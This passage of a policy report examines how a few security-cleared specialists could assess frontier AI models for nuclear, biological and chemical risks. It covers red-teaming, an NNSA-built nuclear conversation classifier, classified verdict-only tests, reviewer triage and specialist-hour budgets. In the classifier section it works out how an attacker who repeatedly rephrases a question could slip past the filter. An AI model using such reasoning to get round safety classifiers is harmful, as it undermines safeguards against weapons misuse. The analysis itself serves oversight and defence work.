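Outsiders also know less about the obstacles that past weapons programmes faced. Historians and interviewers, including Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, have recovered part of this history, but veterans may leave out details that are still secret. The open tests have a related weakness because they rely on safe substitutes. BACUS used harmless bacteria, the laboratory trial used a harmless virus, and the Virology Capabilities Test omits hazardous material. Someone has to judge how well the results apply to a real pathogen.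 Scientists with select agent approval can make that judgement for laboratory work without a clearance, but for later steps the best evidence may be classified.

Cleared analysts have the most obvious advantage in judging what an adversary wants. Outsiders can study only attacks and plots that have become public. Gupta and colleagues based their attackers on real cases and used the success rate of known historical attempts to set some of their thresholds. This works for the kinds of attackers already on record, but it cannot reveal a new group that only intelligence agencies have noticed.

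Secret information can also mislead. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, partly because they believed a source who had invented his story. A presidential commission later found them "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*, a 2004 critique of US biodefence research, lists "mirror-imaging" as one reason such research can go wrong. Mirror-imaging means that analysts assume an enemy would solve a technical problem the same way they would. Public information at the time suggested that al-Qaeda's biological work was rudimentary, yet government research was preparing for far more advanced terrorists.

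Most attackers, like experts without clearances, have no access to classified knowledge. An expert who knows the open literature is a reasonable stand-in for the best advice these attackers could find without a model, and so can judge whether the model adds to it. This argument is weaker for governments, which have secrets of their own, and for insiders. The 2001 anthrax letters appear to have contained material from a US biodefence laboratory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Insiders already have much of the knowledge a model might supply, but they could still use help with an unfamiliar step.

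Another advantage of open work is that anyone can check it. After an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, US officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but their evidence was secret and few people could check it. Some prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible. The officials were right, but the public proof came only in 1994, when a team led by one of those scientists, Matthew Meselson, published a map showing that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

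### A study that would settle the question

A comparison of cleared and uncleared reviewers would be hard to interpret because the two groups have had different careers. A better study would recruit only people who hold clearances but have not seen the secret files on the subject. Such people exist because the need-to-know rule limits clearance holders to the files their work requires. Organisers would brief a random half of the recruits on the secret files on the subject, so any difference between the halves would come from the secret information.

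Forty reviewers would make two groups of 20. Each reviewer would mark the same 60 answers from AI models without knowing which model wrote them, and a separate panel would set the correct marks from the records of past weapons programmes. At half an hour an answer, the marking would take each reviewer about four working days. A national laboratory could host the exercise on a classified system. The organisers could add a third group of uncleared experts with similar experience, but officials would first have to remove any answers that contained secrets.

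The main result should be how often the secret briefing changes the verdict on whether an answer is dangerous, with missed dangers and false alarms counted separately. If the two halves reached the same majority verdict on all 60 answers, the true rate of disagreement on similar answers would probably be below 5% (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of cases). The government could publish these totals without releasing any of the answers.

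The study would be most valuable for biological and chemical threats from well-funded teams. Anthropic has already had to judge those threats with a few experts, and nobody outside government can say whether a classified briefing would have changed its judgment. Nuclear weapon design would be the least useful place to start, because secret information almost certainly matters there.

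## How can a few cleared specialists cover more models?

A few cleared specialists can cover more models if they build their judgement into tools that companies can run without them, and leave cases that involve no secrets to other reviewers. The best example of such a tool so far is the nuclear filter that NNSA built with Anthropic. A reserve of outside experts could also add people, but the one President Trump ordered in June 2026 seems largely unimplemented.

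### A filter built without sharing secrets

The filter grew out of red-teaming. In April 2024, NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a year of this work, NNSA and Anthropic started on the safeguard that Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes.

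NNSA could not show Anthropic nuclear secrets, and Anthropic could not show NNSA its users' conversations. NNSA's specialists therefore drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff then turned it into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as they happen.

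To test the classifier without real conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more, over 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because missed prompts were the only errors (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). With exactly 300 prompts, the results would look roughly like this:

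| Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 219 harmful | 208 | 11 |
| 81 harmless | 0 | 81 |

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the usual rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as 3.7% (3 ÷ 81). Even a much lower rate would matter, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If ten of 100,000 such conversations were harmful, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, alongside nine or ten correct ones.

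The missed prompts are also a problem, because an attacker can rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 41% (1 − 0.948¹⁰). But the failed attempts would trigger flags, and a run of flags from one account should attract attention.

Anthropic first used the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a useful blind test, but their prompts were deliberately alarming and probably easier to spot than a careful attacker's.

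The classifier could save specialists a great deal of time. NNSA's staff spent a year red-teaming, wrote the list and checked a few hundred labels, and the classifier can now screen any number of conversations. Because it examines the conversation, Anthropic can also use it with later models. Other developers could build their own versions without asking NNSA to repeat its work. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose AI-Nuclear Workstream publishes material only after experts have reviewed it.

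Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, thinks the classifier may protect very little. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf calls it "security theater" and argues that it is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a fair objection to any claim that the classifier keeps secrets safe, but a model could also be dangerous without having seen anything secret, since the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a credible bomb from public sources. Anthropic's account leaves out what NNSA's red-teaming found, so it is hard to tell how much danger there was to begin with.

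The classifier also cannot replace a hazard assessment, because it does not measure what a model can do. It reduces the harm if an assessment misses something, as long as the company keeps it running, which is not guaranteed. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No company's filter can protect an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

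A tool like this can outlast the partnership that produced it. Salem reported that in March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the government, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, but it would need cleared specialists to tell it when the list of indicators was out of date.

### Tests that return only a verdict

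A developer can also put a copy of its model on a classified government system, where cleared specialists test it and report only whether it crossed a threshold. The developer's staff then need no clearances. The test questions stay secret, so specialists can write them once and use them on every company's models without worrying that a developer will train on them. If the questions have fixed answers, a computer on the same system can do much of the grading.

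The method works badly when a model fails, because the developer has to guess which answers to train out. If each attempt takes 60 hours of specialists' time, five attempts take 300 hours, and the developer may still not know what was wrong. A list of indicators could help. NNSA gave Anthropic one that described what to look for without revealing which answers were correct. Preparing such a list takes longer than giving a verdict, but specialists would not have to repeat the work for each attempt.

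Unclassified testing is more useful to engineers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access to the company's systems at several stages of development. Testers who find a flaw early can explain it while there is still time to fix it.

The public learns even less than the developer. In early 2026, CAISI and other US government bodies spent a week testing whether Claude Opus 4.6 could give biology experts accurate protocols and workable ideas. Anthropic mentioned the exercise in the model's system card but gave no result. The new federal cyber tests are no more open so far. When the White House finished designing them in August, an official gave no details of the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By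 September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over how little they had disclosed about their testing of frontier models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

Agencies could save more time by accepting each other's assessments. The Federation of American Scientists models its proposal for outside assessors partly on FedRAMP, the programme that lets federal agencies reuse one security review of a cloud service. If the NSA, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre treated classified AI tests the same way, one team could test a model for all three, but any mistake it made would mislead all of them.

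### Harmless tasks that need similar skills

Specialists can sometimes replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that requires the same skills. They choose the task and decide what counts as a good answer, and people without clearances can do the rest of the work. The results are also easier to publish.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 included an exercise of this kind, run with the firm Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The exercise tested whether a model could stand in for rare expertise, which is also the central question about new biological weapons.

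The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Specialists noticed some things the model missed, such as a conflict between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the firm that generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario.

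With only five teams, one unusually good biologist could change the result. It is also unclear how far the result applies to weapons. Planning a crop's defence and planning an attack on people both require reading the literature and choosing between designs, but an attacker also has to make the weapon work and avoid being caught. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for new weapons, even though the generalists did so well with the crop disease.

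A low score on a harmless task is easier to interpret than a high one. SecureBio wrote a set of "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways. A model that did badly on them would be unlikely to help invent a weapon, so specialists could skip it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the set, up from 52% for the previous Opus model. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on some of the questions. But Anthropic could not say what score should count as dangerous, and treated the questions as only a weak signal.

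Models are also becoming too capable for these tests. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in another computational biology set, so a developer can no longer use that threshold to clear its strongest models. Substitute tasks therefore save specialists the most time on weaker models, and specialists still need to assess the strongest ones.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to cleared reviewers

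Experts without clearances can grade most biological, chemical and cyber answers, so they can review them first and pass only the ones they are unsure about to cleared reviewers. The cleared reviewers should also check a random sample of the rest, because the first group may be confidently wrong.

Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers. The first reviewers pass on 200, and cleared reviewers check those and a random 5% of the other 800, so they read 240 answers instead of 1,000. But if five dangerous answers are among the 800, the sample has only about a 23% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.95⁵). Checking half of the 800 would raise the chance to 97%, but cleared reviewers would then have to read 600 answers. It might be better for them to check the kinds of answer that the first reviewers have wrongly judged safe before.

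The first reviewers can also miss a danger by asking the wrong questions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked some of its own science fellows to join the red-teaming for the first time. They tried to design a weapon, following much the same instructions as the outside experts, and their plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful answers. Less expert testers working alone could have reported that the model was safe when they had only failed to get useful answers from it.

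Nuclear weapon design is the hardest subject to review this way because uncleared reviewers should not read answers that might contain Restricted Data. The first stage therefore also needs cleared people or a program on a classified system. Uncleared reviewers could still handle questions about theft, smuggling and other subjects that do not involve secrets.

Companies already sort whole models in a similar way. Anthropic may skip its most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance frontier capabilities. Anthropic says it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. This is a sensible way to save specialists' time, but small improvements across successive models could add up to a large one without ever triggering a full test. A company could guard against this by comparing each new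 model with the last one that specialists fully tested, not just with its immediate predecessor.

### Reserves and fellowships

The methods described so far make better use of the specialists who are already available. A standing pool would add people the government could call on at short notice.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. That deadline passed on October 3. OPM could have met it just by starting to plan, because the memorandum sets no date for the reserve to have members. The memorandum also doesn't specify the reserve's size, pay or clearance rules. OPM does not seem to have announced any members or a budget since June.

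The White House's *Fact Sheet* promises "top non-governmental experts", and Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* describes private-sector staff who would help as needed. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea of such a reserve "novel and untested" and predicts problems with clearance times, intellectual property and private-sector pay. The reserve's AI experts could save virologists and weapons designers time by running the model for them and helping them get the best results from it.

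The Institute for Law & AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have worked out a similar idea in more detail. Their National AI Reserve Corps would be a pool of technical experts who already had clearances. Members would train together regularly and serve for short periods as special government employees, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The institutes suggest that the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST could host it.

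Such a corps would still be needed if vetting became faster, whether through AI or other means. Even the government's quicker hiring routes routinely take three to six months, so an expert who got a clearance overnight could still miss a 30-day test. The expert might also have a conflict of interest or an employer who refused to release them. A reserve can settle these matters in advance and find out who is good at the work. Job protection would be especially valuable because, as the institutes point out, employers most want to keep these people during a crisis.

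Such a reserve would take effort to maintain. Clearances depend on a continuing need for access, so members would need real classified work between crises. The institutes also propose a simpler option, in which contractors keep experts on retainer. This avoids some of the hiring rules, but the government would have to sign the contracts before a crisis.

Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, launched in June 2026, places experienced technical and policy people in federal offices on an accelerated timeline. According to Horizon, OPM's Tech Force programme gives technologists temporary government jobs, and Executive Order 14409 uses it to expand cyber hiring. Both programmes help understaffed offices with daily work, but neither creates a group that can set other work aside for an urgent test. Fellows who need clearances may also have to wait for them.

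These pools may include some of the same people. A weapons chemist could belong to a reserve, help the TRAINS taskforce, serve on an emergency-response team and advise an AI company. Four lists of 30 names would contain only 60 experts if each person were on two lists. If all four organisations needed help in the same week, each would get an average of 15.

NSPM-11 limits the reserve to people outside government, which should reduce the overlap with federal staff. It is unclear whether this excludes employees of the national laboratories, most of whom work for contractors. The institutes want agencies to inventory their AI security experts, including their clearances. Agencies could compare these inventories with the reserve's list before an emergency to find people who are on both.

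### A budget of specialist hours

A simple formula shows how much work a pool of specialists would face in a year:

*cleared hours needed = models × tests per model × expert hours per test × share needing cleared review*

Suppose the government wants to assess 24 models a year with eight tests each, and each test takes 150 hours of expert work, 40% of which requires a clearance. These invented figures give 11,520 hours of cleared work a year. Thirty part-time specialists who each worked 20 eight-hour days a year would supply 4,800 hours, or 42% of that work.

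| Term | At first | Halved | One way to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 24 | 12 | Fully test only those that push the frontier |
| Tests per model | 8 | 4 | Skip tests that a low score on a harmless task makes unnecessary |
| Hours per test | 150 | 75 | Reuse secret questions and mark them by computer |
| Share needing cleared review | 40% | 20% | Let uncleared experts sort the answers first |

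Halving any one term reduces the total to 5,760 hours, still 960 more than the pool can supply. Halving two reduces it to 2,880, which leaves time to spare. But if half the pool's members were busy with another organisation's emergency, the supply would fall to 2,400 hours, and even halving two terms would not be enough.

The terms also affect one another. Suppose two of the eight tests concern nuclear weapon design and need cleared experts throughout, while the other six need them for only 20% of the work. The average is still 40%. If the government then halves the number of tests by dropping four of those six, the share of the remaining work that needs a clearance rises to 60%, and the total falls only to 8,640 hours.

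The shortage also differs between tests, which the average doesn't show. The two nuclear tests need 7,200 hours and the other six need 4,320. If ten of the 30 specialists know nuclear weapons, they can supply 1,600 hours and the other twenty 3,200. Better sorting by uncleared experts could halve the cleared work on the other six tests to 2,160 hours, well below the 3,200 available. But the ten nuclear specialists could fully test only five of the 24 models, so someone would have to choose which five.
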